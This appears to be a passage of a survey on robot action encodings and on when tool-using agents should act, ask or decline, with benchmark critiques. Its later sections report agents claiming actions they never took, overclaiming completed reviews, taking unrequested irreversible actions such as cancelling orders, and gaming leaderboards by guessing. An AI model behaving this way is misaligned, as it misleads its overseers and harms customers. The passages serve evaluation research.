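FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm however often the controller takes new values, because sampling a smooth movement more often adds little information. The models trained with FAST learned both tasks on which binning had failed.

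### Several spellings of one movement

The numbers 5, −2, 0, 0 could become the tokens "5, −2" and "0, 0", or "5" and "−2, 0, 0". Both splits decode to the same movement, but FAST always picks the same one, and training penalizes the model for producing any other.

Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026), in *TOAST*, vary the split during training instead. Each time a demonstration comes up, their software finds the 64 likeliest ways to split it and draws one of them. Split $t^i$ of the movement $q$ has the probability

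$$P(t^i \mid q) \approx \frac{P(t^i)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=1}^{64} P(t^j)^\alpha}$$

where $P(t^i)$ is the product of how common its tokens are. A small $\alpha$ makes the draw more even, and a large one nearly always selects the likeliest split.

The team trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with different encodings on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. Each figure is the average success rate of three trained models, with 2,000 attempts per model.

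| Encoding | All demonstrations | A quarter | A sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bins | 89.5% | 70.7% | 37.8% |
| FAST, with a vocabulary from the same data as TOAST | 92.4% | 71.3% | 34.4% |
| TOAST, always the same split | 90.9% | 69.8% | 36.0% |
| TOAST, varied splits | 91.4% | 75.3% | 42.8% |

Varying the split made almost no difference with all the demonstrations, but it added 6.8 points with a sixteenth of them. Bins also did surprisingly well. LIBERO runs at only 10 steps a second, so bins need just 70 tokens and the copying problem is mild.

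Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so most teams have an amount of data closer to the last column than the first. On a real arm, with 60 to 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks, models trained with varied splits succeeded in 50.8% of attempts, compared with 35.0% for a fixed split and 30.8% for the published version of FAST. Models trained with a fixed split often failed at precise movements, such as grasping the rim of a plate. Varying the splits changes only the training examples, so it adds no computation at run time.

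### Token sequences that don't decode

A FAST model can generate a sequence that doesn't correspond to any movement. *OAT* (2026) explains that this happens because FAST tokens stand for varying numbers of wave strengths, while the controller needs a fixed total. A movement of 32 steps with seven values each requires exactly 224 numbers. If the tokens expand to 223, the software can't arrange them into a movement. Adding a zero at the end isn't a safe fix, because if the missing number belongs in the middle, all the later ones are still assigned to the wrong joint or wave.

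How often a model writes a sequence that cannot be decoded seems to depend on the model. *ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures with a small FAST model, although the encodings of human demonstrations decoded without trouble. Shirai and colleagues report that their models rarely failed this way. When one did, they discarded the sequence and ran the model again on the next camera image. Shirai and colleagues used a much larger model that was already trained on images and text, and it always chose the most likely token. Zhan and colleagues trained a four-layer network from scratch and drew each token at random from the ten most likely, which gives it many more chances to miscount.

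*Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) lists three requirements for a good encoding: short sequences, a useful order, and "total decodability", meaning that any sequence the model writes should produce a movement. The paper's proposed encoding, OAT, achieves total decodability by putting the rough movement in the first tokens and the details in later ones, so that even the beginning of a sequence decodes. LMP-tok, from *Latent Memory Palace* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also accepts sequences of any length.

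As with function calls, valid output can still be wrong. A sequence that decodes perfectly can drive the gripper into the table.

### Learned codes

OAT and LMP-tok learn their codes from recorded movement instead of using a fixed formula like the cosine transform. In a typical design, one neural network compresses a chunk of movement into a few short lists of numbers, and a codebook turns these into tokens, much as in ToolWeaver. A second network turns the tokens back into movement, and training adjusts both networks and the codebook until the reconstructed movement is close to the original.

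*M²Tok* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses several small codebooks instead of one large one. Splitting 1,024 entries among four codebooks, for example, allows $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. On the paper's simulated two-armed tasks, M²Tok's average error after decoding was 0.0024, compared with 0.0055 for FAST.

ReAT encodes 32 steps of movement as eight tokens. After each token, the software decodes the movement so far, subtracts it from the demonstration and encodes the difference as the next token, so each token corrects errors left by the earlier ones. When Zhan and colleagues encoded the whole movement at once, success on ten long LIBERO tasks fell from 71% to 60%.

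ReAT was compared with other methods on the same tasks and on stacking real buckets. The last row is for a continuous generator, which uses no tokens.

| Method | Tokens for 32 steps | Time per prediction | Success on LIBERO | Buckets stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bins | 224 | 381 ms | 12% | 0 of 20 |
| FAST | 51 | 98 ms | 21% | 0 of 20 |
| OAT | 8 | 21 ms | 61% | 8 of 20 |
| ReAT | 8 | 24 ms | 71% | 14 of 20 |
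| Diffusion | none | 24 ms | 68% | 0 of 20 |

FAST's 21% score reflects the small network as much as the encoding, since larger pretrained models score above 90% with FAST on LIBERO. But the short codes clearly made learning easier for a small network.

Bins and FAST also reproduced the demonstrations more accurately than ReAT did, yet led to far fewer successes. But Xu and colleagues attribute M²Tok's higher success rates to its accuracy. Accuracy presumably helps when the encodings are otherwise similar, but a very accurate encoding is of little use if the model can't learn to predict it.

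Learned codes can also fail on unfamiliar movement. When Shirai and colleagues trained the codebook of VQ-VLA, an earlier design, only on the DROID recordings, the resulting model succeeded in 0% of LIBERO tasks. They had to add LIBERO demonstrations to the codebook's training data.

### Sending each step as soon as it's ready

FAST and most learned codes produce movement only after the model has written every token for the chunk. ActionCodec2, published in November 2026 by Dong, Liu and colleagues, outputs each movement step as soon as the tokens for that step are complete.

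ActionCodec2 has no neural network of its own. Each token represents one or more small fixed movements, and the encoder chooses tokens to cancel the error left by earlier steps. Suppose an arm is meant to move 3.4 millimetres in each of three steps, and the available movements are multiples of 10 millimetres. Rounding each step separately gives 0, so after three steps the arm is 10.2 millimetres behind. ActionCodec2 adds the leftover error to the next step before rounding, so it chooses 0, then 10, then 0, and the arm ends up 0.2 millimetres behind. The error never exceeds 5 millimetres.

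This also keeps the list of movements short. If one step can cover a range of $\Delta a$ and the permitted error is $\epsilon$, each direction needs

$$N = \left\lceil 1 + \frac{\Delta a}{2\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

movements. An arm that can move 80 millimetres either way in a step needs 17, whereas bins for every position in a four-metre workspace would number 400. Merging common combinations into single tokens then brings the average down to 8.8 tokens per second at 15 steps a second, compared with 105 for bins. The model can't get stuck in an undecodable sequence either, since a token is always available for each direction that is still missing.

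Dong and colleagues trained the same VLA with each encoding. On LIBERO, the best version of ActionCodec2 succeeded in 98.2% of attempts and FAST in 92.8%. In those tests, the simulation paused while the model computed. When the simulation kept running, FAST fell to 35.9% because the arm stood still while waiting for the next chunk. One version of ActionCodec2 reached 91.0% when it sent each step as soon as it was ready, but only 73.1% when it waited to send them until the chunk was complete.

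General-purpose models can also use these tokens. Dong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work out the right order of three blocks by moving them with a simulated arm. When the model specified a target position for every half second, it needed about 45 decisions per attempt at the answer. When it used motion tokens and could save useful sequences as named actions, which are very similar to ordinary tools, it needed 17 decisions per attempt in the first round and 8.3 by the fourth.

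### Plain digits and words

A model can also write the numbers as text. *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) scaled each value to a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write these numbers separated by spaces, without adding tokens or layers. Using 1,000 levels instead of 256 reduces the maximum rounding error from 0.004 to 0.001.

VLA-0 succeeded in 94.7% of LIBERO attempts, more than any other model in the comparison that hadn't been trained on large collections of robot data. The best model trained on such data, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 97.1%. Using 250 levels lowered VLA-0's score by 1.5 points, and using 4,000 brought no gain. Part of its success came from training tricks, such as masking random digits in the training examples so that the model had to use the image instead of merely continuing the series of numbers.

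Writing numbers out as digits is slow. If each digit and space takes one token, a three-digit number takes four, and 350 numbers take 1,400. On a real robot, VLA-0 made four predictions a second, which is fast enough to push an apple across a table but much too slow for quick corrections.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, tested whether it matters that a model already knows the digits it uses to encode movement. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model to write a short plan and then the arm's movements as numbers. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same data but replaced the ten digits with the ten least likely tokens in the vocabulary. The two models used the same number of tokens and differed only in whether those tokens already had a meaning.

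The model with digits and the one with rare tokens performed fairly similarly on simple tasks. The hardest task was to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who didn't appear in the robot data. The model with digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the one with rare tokens in 30%. Both answered general questions about pictures about equally well, so the rare-token model still had its general knowledge but seems to have been worse at using it to move the arm. This fits the earlier finding that models learn named robot skills faster from ordinary words than from arbitrary labels.

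Hancock and colleagues' robot was very slow, though, as a typical cycle of planning and writing took 6.1 seconds. The arm could also move only in straight lines and could not turn its gripper.

In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) replaced OpenVLA's bins with numbers written out to four decimals, such as 0.0312. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 35.0% to 50.3%, although success at opening drawers fell from 17% to 1%. The gain was larger when the team mixed questions about pictures into the training, with 51.1% success for bins and 78.2% for written numbers, because the written-out movements had the same form as the answers. Writing out the numbers and adding a second image encoder together made the models take 1.5 to 2.3 times as long to respond.

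### Generating movement without tokens

Many robot models avoid the problem by attaching a second network to the vision-language model. This network outputs movements directly as numbers instead of tokens. Diffusion and flow matching let it produce one of several possible movements by starting from random noise and gradually refining it. Training the network to predict the average demonstration would work badly, because if half the demonstrators went round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would hit the cup.

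In flow matching, as Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, describe it, training mixes a demonstrated movement $A$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$A_\tau = (1-\tau)A + \tau\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $\epsilon - A$, the direction from the movement to the noise. Suppose the correct value is 0.3 and the noise is 1.1. Halfway between them, at $\tau = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.7 and the direction is 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.7 gives 0.3. At run time the network starts from pure noise and typically takes about ten such steps. Each step updates every number in the chunk at once, so a chunk of 700 numbers needs no more steps than a chunk of 35.

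Continuous generators are fast. Pertsch and colleagues compared two versions of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The flow version took about 100 milliseconds to produce a second of movement, and the FAST version took about 750. They did equally well on tasks as difficult as folding laundry, but the FAST version took a fifth of the computing time to train. In tests on unfamiliar tables, it also followed instructions more closely than the flow version, which often ignored them.

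Gong and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because, in most of these designs, the vision-language model processes the scene only once and the second network then refines the movement alone. Their model, JADE, feeds the unfinished movement back into the vision-language model at every step. On four real-world tasks for two arms, this raised average success by 20.8 points over π0.5, the successor to π0. On RoboDojo, a hard benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, JADE did better than the other models based on π0.5 but succeeded only 12.67% of the time.

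Hybrid systems use tokens in training but control the robot with continuous movement. In *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model learns to predict tokens for each demonstration while a flow network learns the exact movement from the same internal state. The tokens give the vision-language model a clear signal about what the arm should do. The software switches off the token output when the robot runs, so it adds no delay. Replacing FAST's tokens with X-Tokenizer's learned ones in this arrangement raised the score on long tasks from 61.0 to 69.25, even though neither kind of token controlled the arm.

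Most leading VLAs with published designs now generate continuous movement. Gong and colleagues describe diffusion and flow generators as the usual choice in recent work, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. But π0.5 is a hybrid that trains on action tokens first and learns flow matching afterwards. The main practical argument against using tokens on the robot has been that they are too slow, but that argument is getting weaker. ActionCodec2 responded in 29 to 66 milliseconds on a real arm, within the 67 milliseconds that a controller running at 15 steps a second allows.

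## Deciding when to act, ask or do nothing

Suppose a customer with two recent orders writes, "Please refund my order." The agent can't know which one she means. If it writes its output as text, it can reply with a question. A decision head can't do this, because its softmax divides all the probability among the actions on its list. A text agent can't reply with a question either if the developer has set the service to require a function call. It could put its question into `send_email`, but the harness would treat that as an ordinary email and not wait for the answer.

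### Actions for asking, declining and stopping

A complete action vocabulary for the shop therefore needs three more entries. `ask_customer` sends a question and pauses until the answer arrives, `decline` gives a reason and can pass the case to a person, and `finish` ends the task.

An agent with no way to decline uses whatever tool it has. For example, the small Qwen3 model refused correctly less often once a grammar limited it to tool names. An agent also needs a way to stop, or it keeps working. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that scores five actions at each step: respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify and stop. Removing the controls on stopping raised the tokens used per question from about 1,300 to over 2,700 and improved the answers only slightly. A plain ReAct agent did better than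 both versions with about 550 tokens, so the result supports having a stop action but not the controller as a whole.

A model given these actions may still use them badly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a browser, an `ask_user` action and a `finish` action. Simulated users put 74 tasks into their own words and often left out requirements. The agents met 44% of the requirements, down from 69% with the original instructions. They asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of these were about something the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question didn't recover the loss.

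### Needless calls and missed calls

An agent can call a tool when it shouldn't, or fail to call one when it should. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *To Call or Not to Call* by having models answer the same questions without web search, with compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search. One set of questions asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. The table gives factual accuracy scores from 0 to 1 and, in brackets, the share of questions for which the model searched.

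| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but scored no better than if it had never searched, so it must often have searched for the wrong things. The last column is somewhat inflated, because picking the better of two answers afterwards also picks lucky ones. Needless searches can also make answers worse, as they did for 48 of the 150 questions that gpt-oss-120b answered well without searching.

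Telling models to use tools sparingly removed needed calls along with unnecessary ones in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The tasks ranged from naming the capital of France to multiplying numbers in the trillions. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When calls were discouraged, the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call avoided per task.

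A needless call does more harm when it changes something than when it only runs a search. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but not the other because, for example, a detail is missing, two instructions conflict, or no tool can do the job. Seventeen models averaged 80.6% correct on the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% on those they should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was level with it and was the only model better at holding back than at acting.

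The agents noticed missing tools more reliably than conflicting evidence. Some also noticed problems too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent should therefore check that it can complete a sequence of actions before taking a step it can't undo.

The effect of an incomplete request depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks a total of 20,160 times with five models and four harnesses. They varied whether the goals, background information or restrictions were complete, ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the test gave them no answer. Unclear restrictions lowered the completion rate by 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected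 the restrictions fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would allow them to complete much of the unfinished work but would prevent few of the violations. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists, so the shop has to write down its refund limit or enforce it in code.

Agents can also ask too much. *LHAW* (2026), a test with long tasks and an `ask_user` tool, found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any questions. The Gemini models more often asked too little. Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions.

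### Actions reported but never taken

An agent sometimes tells a customer that it has issued a refund when the harness has no record of a tool call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models for this behavior, using simulated calendars, weather services and medical records. Depending on the model, in 0% to 42.5% of runs the agent reported a result although no tool had run.

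Gurram's harness was largely responsible for the missing tool calls. It didn't stop the model after an action, so the model could write the action and a final answer in the same output. The harness then accepted the answer and never ran the action. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs without a call. Current function-calling formats prevent this with a marker that ends the call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with its own function-calling format.

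Newer models with better harnesses still give false reports. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a test that puts agents under pressure. In it, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of mailbox queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

Agents also exaggerate without such pressure. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted into their context windows. In 67.9% of runs, there was at least one file from which the agent read no distinctive line. In four-fifths of those runs, the agent either claimed that its review was complete or didn't mention the gap. That share was 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

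*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined users' reports of agent failures and found that 10.3% concerned actions the agent had misreported. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions.

The opposite error, in which an agent acts and then claims to have refused, is rarer but more alarming. It occurred in 2.6% of the runs where the agents tested by Liu and colleagues should have held back. A shop can guard against both errors by having ordinary code write the confirmation from the payment system's result, so that the agent can't announce a refund that didn't happen or conceal one that did.

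### A direction inside the model that controls calling

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside the open-weight model Qwen3-8B for the decision to call a tool. When its separate thinking step is off, the model begins every tool call with a marker token, so its first token shows whether it will call a tool or reply in text.

The team wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, the model called a tool, but asked to "discuss" the same function, it replied in text. They kept 500 pairs that showed this contrast, used 300 to find the difference inside the model and held back 200 for testing. At layer 24, they subtracted the model's internal state for the second request from its state for the first and averaged the results:

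$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

The result is a direction, which is a list of numbers. Adding it to the model's internal state on "discuss" requests raised the share of responses that began with a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on "write" requests lowered that share from 100% to 0%.

The same direction worked for web searches, database queries and emails. The team adjusted its length for each kind of tool, using examples from that area, and tested it on 100 new pairs for each kind. Adding the direction always started a call and subtracting it always prevented one, while a random direction of the same length changed nothing. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, without any adjustment. Adding the direction turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it prevented 36.7%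 of calls.

The experiments also suggest why agents make needless calls. With the usual tool descriptions and format instructions in the prompt, a neutrally worded request had an 85% chance of starting a call. With the format instructions alone, the chance was close to 100%, even for "discuss" requests. The model seems to call tools by default, and words like "discuss" make a call less likely.

Gong and colleagues found similar directions in six other open-weight models, but had to compute a separate one for each. In Granite-3.3-8B, the direction changed only 43% of decisions about searches, databases and emails. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial model. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra or Claude has such a direction, or that one would control a model that reasons at length before acting. The tests also measured only whether a call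 began, not whether the call or its arguments were right.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of steering models with directions that start or prevent tool calls, to see whether they helped models decide when to call. The model had to call a tool if it had everything it needed, ask if an argument was missing, and decline if no tool fitted. Qwen3-8B responded correctly in 32% of cases without help, in 40.5% with a written instruction and in 42% with the best steering method. After a follow-up message supplied the missing argument or tool, the written instruction did better than steering.

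Reading a model's internal state may be more useful than changing it. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this state to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They then used its prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Like Dyad, the method requires access to the model's internal state. It predicts whether the model needs help, but doesn't determine whether an action is justified, such as giving a customer a refund.

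### When a refund is worth the risk

For a refund, the decision depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose a correct refund saves the shop $2, a wrong one costs $50, and asking the customer costs $0.50 and always settles the matter. If $p$ is the probability that the refund is correct, the expected values are

$$V_{\text{act}} = 2p - 50(1-p), \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = 2p - 0.50, \qquad V_{\text{decline}} = 0$$

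The agent earns $2 from a correct refund whether or not it asks first, so the $2 doesn't affect the choice between acting without asking and asking. Acting without asking is better only if $50(1-p) < 0.50$, which means $p$ is above 99%. Asking is better than declining if $2p > 0.50$, which means $p$ is above 25%.

| Probability that the refund is correct | Act | Ask | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
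| 99.5% | $1.74 | $1.49 | $0 | Act |
| 97% | $0.44 | $1.44 | $0 | Ask |
| 90% | −$3.20 | $1.30 | $0 | Ask |
| 20% | −$39.60 | −$0.10 | $0 | Decline |

Without an action for asking, the agent should issue a refund when it is more than 96.2% likely to be correct and decline it otherwise. The agent would then decline a refund that is 90% likely to be correct, even though a 50-cent question would have settled whether it was.

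The threshold for acting without asking is $1 - c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of asking and $L$ is the loss from a wrong action. If a mistake cost only $5, the agent could act above 90% confidence. Questions don't always settle the matter. If only half did, a useful answer would cost $1 on average and the threshold would fall to 98%. Declining may also cost money, since a wrongly refused customer may not come back, and that would make asking worthwhile at some confidence levels below 25%.

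### Checking whether 99% means 99%

The calculation works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. If only 95% of the refunds it rates at 99.5% are correct, the shop loses an average of $0.60 on each instead of gaining $1.74.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's confidence that a call is warranted from its confidence in its final answer. One can be too high while the other is too low, so a single correction can't fix both. The shop needs to know how confident the agent is that this particular refund is correct, including the order number and amount.

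To check calibration, the shop can collect past cases in which it knows the right decision, group them by the agent's confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. This average can hide the errors that matter most here. If 100 of 1,000 cases have a confidence of 99.5% but only 95% of them are correct, they add less than half a percentage point to the total. The shop should look at the group above its threshold separately. Even if that group contains no errors, it needs about 300 cases before the shop can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%.

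Token probabilities are a poor substitute for this check because they measure how likely the model is to write something, not how likely it is to be right. If the model has just written that the customer deserves a refund, `issue_refund` will be close to certain even if the reasoning is wrong. A mask can also inflate the probability, as when it forced a model that would have written "undelivered" to write "unwanted". Developers can correct token probabilities with temperature scaling, which fits the softmax temperature to labelled cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this for four-option multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than an agent's whole transcript.

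A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In the five-action controller built by Liu and colleagues, the model's estimates of its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.01 with the quality of its answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search makes agents overconfident because the results are noisy but look like evidence. The paper proposes training that rewards accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

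Decision-head scores are easier to use because they cover exactly the available actions. TypeSafe recommends "confidence-gated routing", which sends cases down different paths depending on Jev's confidence. But in Islam's test, Jev was only 97.5% accurate when its confidence was 1.0. At that accuracy, the shop would earn $0.70 per refund by acting and $1.45 by asking. Dyad's scores also need to be checked against measured accuracy, because its training rewards successful actions rather than accurate probabilities.

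None of these numbers is reliable enough to compare directly with a 99% threshold. The shop can still use them to rank its cases and find a cut-off above which its records show almost no errors. To build those records, the agent could ask every customer at first, including those whose refunds look certain. Asking about 300 refunds would cost $150, as much as three wrong refunds.

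## Testing whether an agent acts correctly

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "The lamp from order 1182 arrived broken. Please refund it." The agent calls `orders_issue_refund` with the right order number, a null amount for a full refund, and the reason "damaged". It then cancels order 1190, the same customer's order for a second lamp. An evaluator can check this run in four ways.

| Check | What the evaluator looks at | Result |
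|---|---|---|
| The call matches a reference | The name and arguments of the refund call | Pass |
| The call runs | The payment system's reply | Pass |
| The system ends in the right state | Order 1182, which now shows a refund of 39.90 euros | Pass |
| Nothing else changed | All other records, including order 1190 | Fail |

*𝜏-knowledge*, a report from Sierra, the company behind a well-known customer-service test, describes models that carry out the expected actions and then take others without permission. For example, they file a fraud dispute when the customer only needs a new card.

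An evaluator could catch the cancellation by requiring the agent's calls to match the reference list exactly, but that would also fail an agent for a harmless extra lookup. It would even reject a correct refund if the agent wrote 3990 instead of null, because the arguments would differ from the reference even though the customer would get the same money.

Comparing the shop's records before and after the run avoids both problems. Let $D$ be the changes the agent caused, $R$ the changes the task requires, and $A$ any other changes that are acceptable, such as a confirmation email. The agent passes if

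$$R \subseteq D \subseteq R \cup A$$

The refund is in $R$, so it has to happen. The cancellation is in neither $R$ nor $A$, so the agent fails.

The shop could test its agent as follows:

1. Copy the database, connect the copy to the payment company's test mode, and reset both before every run.
2. For each task, write down what the customer knows and wants, and list $R$ and $A$. Include tasks where the agent should change nothing.
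3. Run the agent, with another model playing the customer.
4. Save every call, every result and the final database, and record whether the agent, the customer or the grader made each change.
5. Apply the four checks and record each result separately.
6. Repeat every task several times.
7. Have a person read the failed runs and a sample of the passed ones.

Separate results make faults easier to find. For example, if a call doesn't match the reference but leaves the records correct, the reference is probably too narrow. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, also recommend separate scores for calling tools, completing the task and reaching the right outcome.

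### The Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard mostly checks whether a model's calls match a reference. For single requests, a program splits each call into its function name and arguments and compares them with the expected ones, without running the function. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present this as a way to test thousands of functions in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Version 4 has 4,441 prompts that work offline, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). For some of these prompts, no function fits and the model should call none.

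The leaderboard also has 800 longer conversations, in which the calls run on simulated systems. The scorer runs the reference calls on a separate copy of the system and, after each turn, compares that copy with the model's. The model fails the whole conversation if there is a single mismatch.

In half of these conversations, one turn lacks a value or a function that the model needs, and the model is supposed to ask for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips that turn, so a model isn't penalized for guessing there. The maintainers had scored the turn for eight days in 2024, then decided to check only whether the model succeeds once it has the missing information. If a model asks a second question on a later turn, it fails because the simulated customer follows a script and can't answer.

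Each incomplete conversation has a complete version, so Liu and Han could score for themselves whether a model correctly decided to act or hold back. They used 223 pairs in which the model should make a change when the request is complete and hold back when it is incomplete. A model that always acts, or never acts, scores 50%.

| Model | Official score | Acted on complete requests | Held back on incomplete ones | Right decisions |
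|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.4 made the best decisions but ranked sixth on the official score. Adding an instruction not to ask questions raised its official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points without measurably improving its decisions. When a value was missing, the model tried to make a change 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%. The opposite instruction improved another model's decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of four categories. Tuning an agent to this leaderboard may therefore train it to guess.

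The grader also makes mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 of the leaderboard's tasks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 20%. The grader failed some correct runs over punctuation or fields irrelevant to the task.

A low score can result from the test or the software around it rather than from the model. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a Qwen2.5 coding model scored 0% on simple Python calls with the documented settings and 96% with a different prompt template and parser. Changing only the template or only the parser recovered none of the calls. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) found that an older version of the test marked correct calls wrong if the model labelled the function `function_name` instead of `name`. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) describes local software that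 rejects requests that contain tools, which the test then records as the model making no call. An evaluator who sees a score near zero should read the raw output before attributing the score to the model.

The best models already do well on single calls. Scores on the longer conversations still differ between models, but the ranking puts a 9-billion-parameter model 20 points above GPT-5.4, so it is a poor guide to which of the two should handle refunds.

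### τ²-bench

In τ²-bench, a model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and the agent has to follow the company's rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the original version compares the final database with a target. Some tasks also require certain words in the agent's reply. Cancelling order 1190 would change the database, so the database comparison would catch it.

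Comparing databases works badly when the right outcome is no change. In one airline task, the customer wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket and the agent should refuse, but an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Running such an agent on a new test takes little effort and shows how many points an agent can score by doing nothing.

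The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many agents on shared software, warns in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrections to all three domains, many based on outside audits. Vaghasiya and colleagues found 11 wrong verdicts in 112 tasks. In one, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed by handing the case to a person without returning anything. In another, the agent correctly quoted $708 for a customer's remaining flights but failed because the answer key required $1,628, which included flights the customer was cancelling.

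Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can misjudge an agent if the grader doesn't run on every conversation. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, investigated why HAL's general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the airline test by 13 points. The grader started only when a conversation ended in a particular way. It had graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and HAL had stored the ungraded ones as failures. When Liu graded all of them, the overall gap disappeared. Publishing the share of runs graded would have revealed the problem.

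Scores from different versions of a grader aren't comparable either. Liu regraded four older files of telephone-company runs with τ²-bench's own command. The command rebuilt the test system without the customer's tools, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but no error stopped the grading. The test's maintainers now list results from versions 1 and 2 separately.

Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the three older domains, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* marks the test as saturated. A newer banking domain is much harder. The agent has to search 698 documents and make an average of 9.5 tool calls per task. GPT-5.2 led with 25.5% in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Both predate GPT-6, but with scores this low, the banking domain could still separate strong models.

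### Tests on a whole computer

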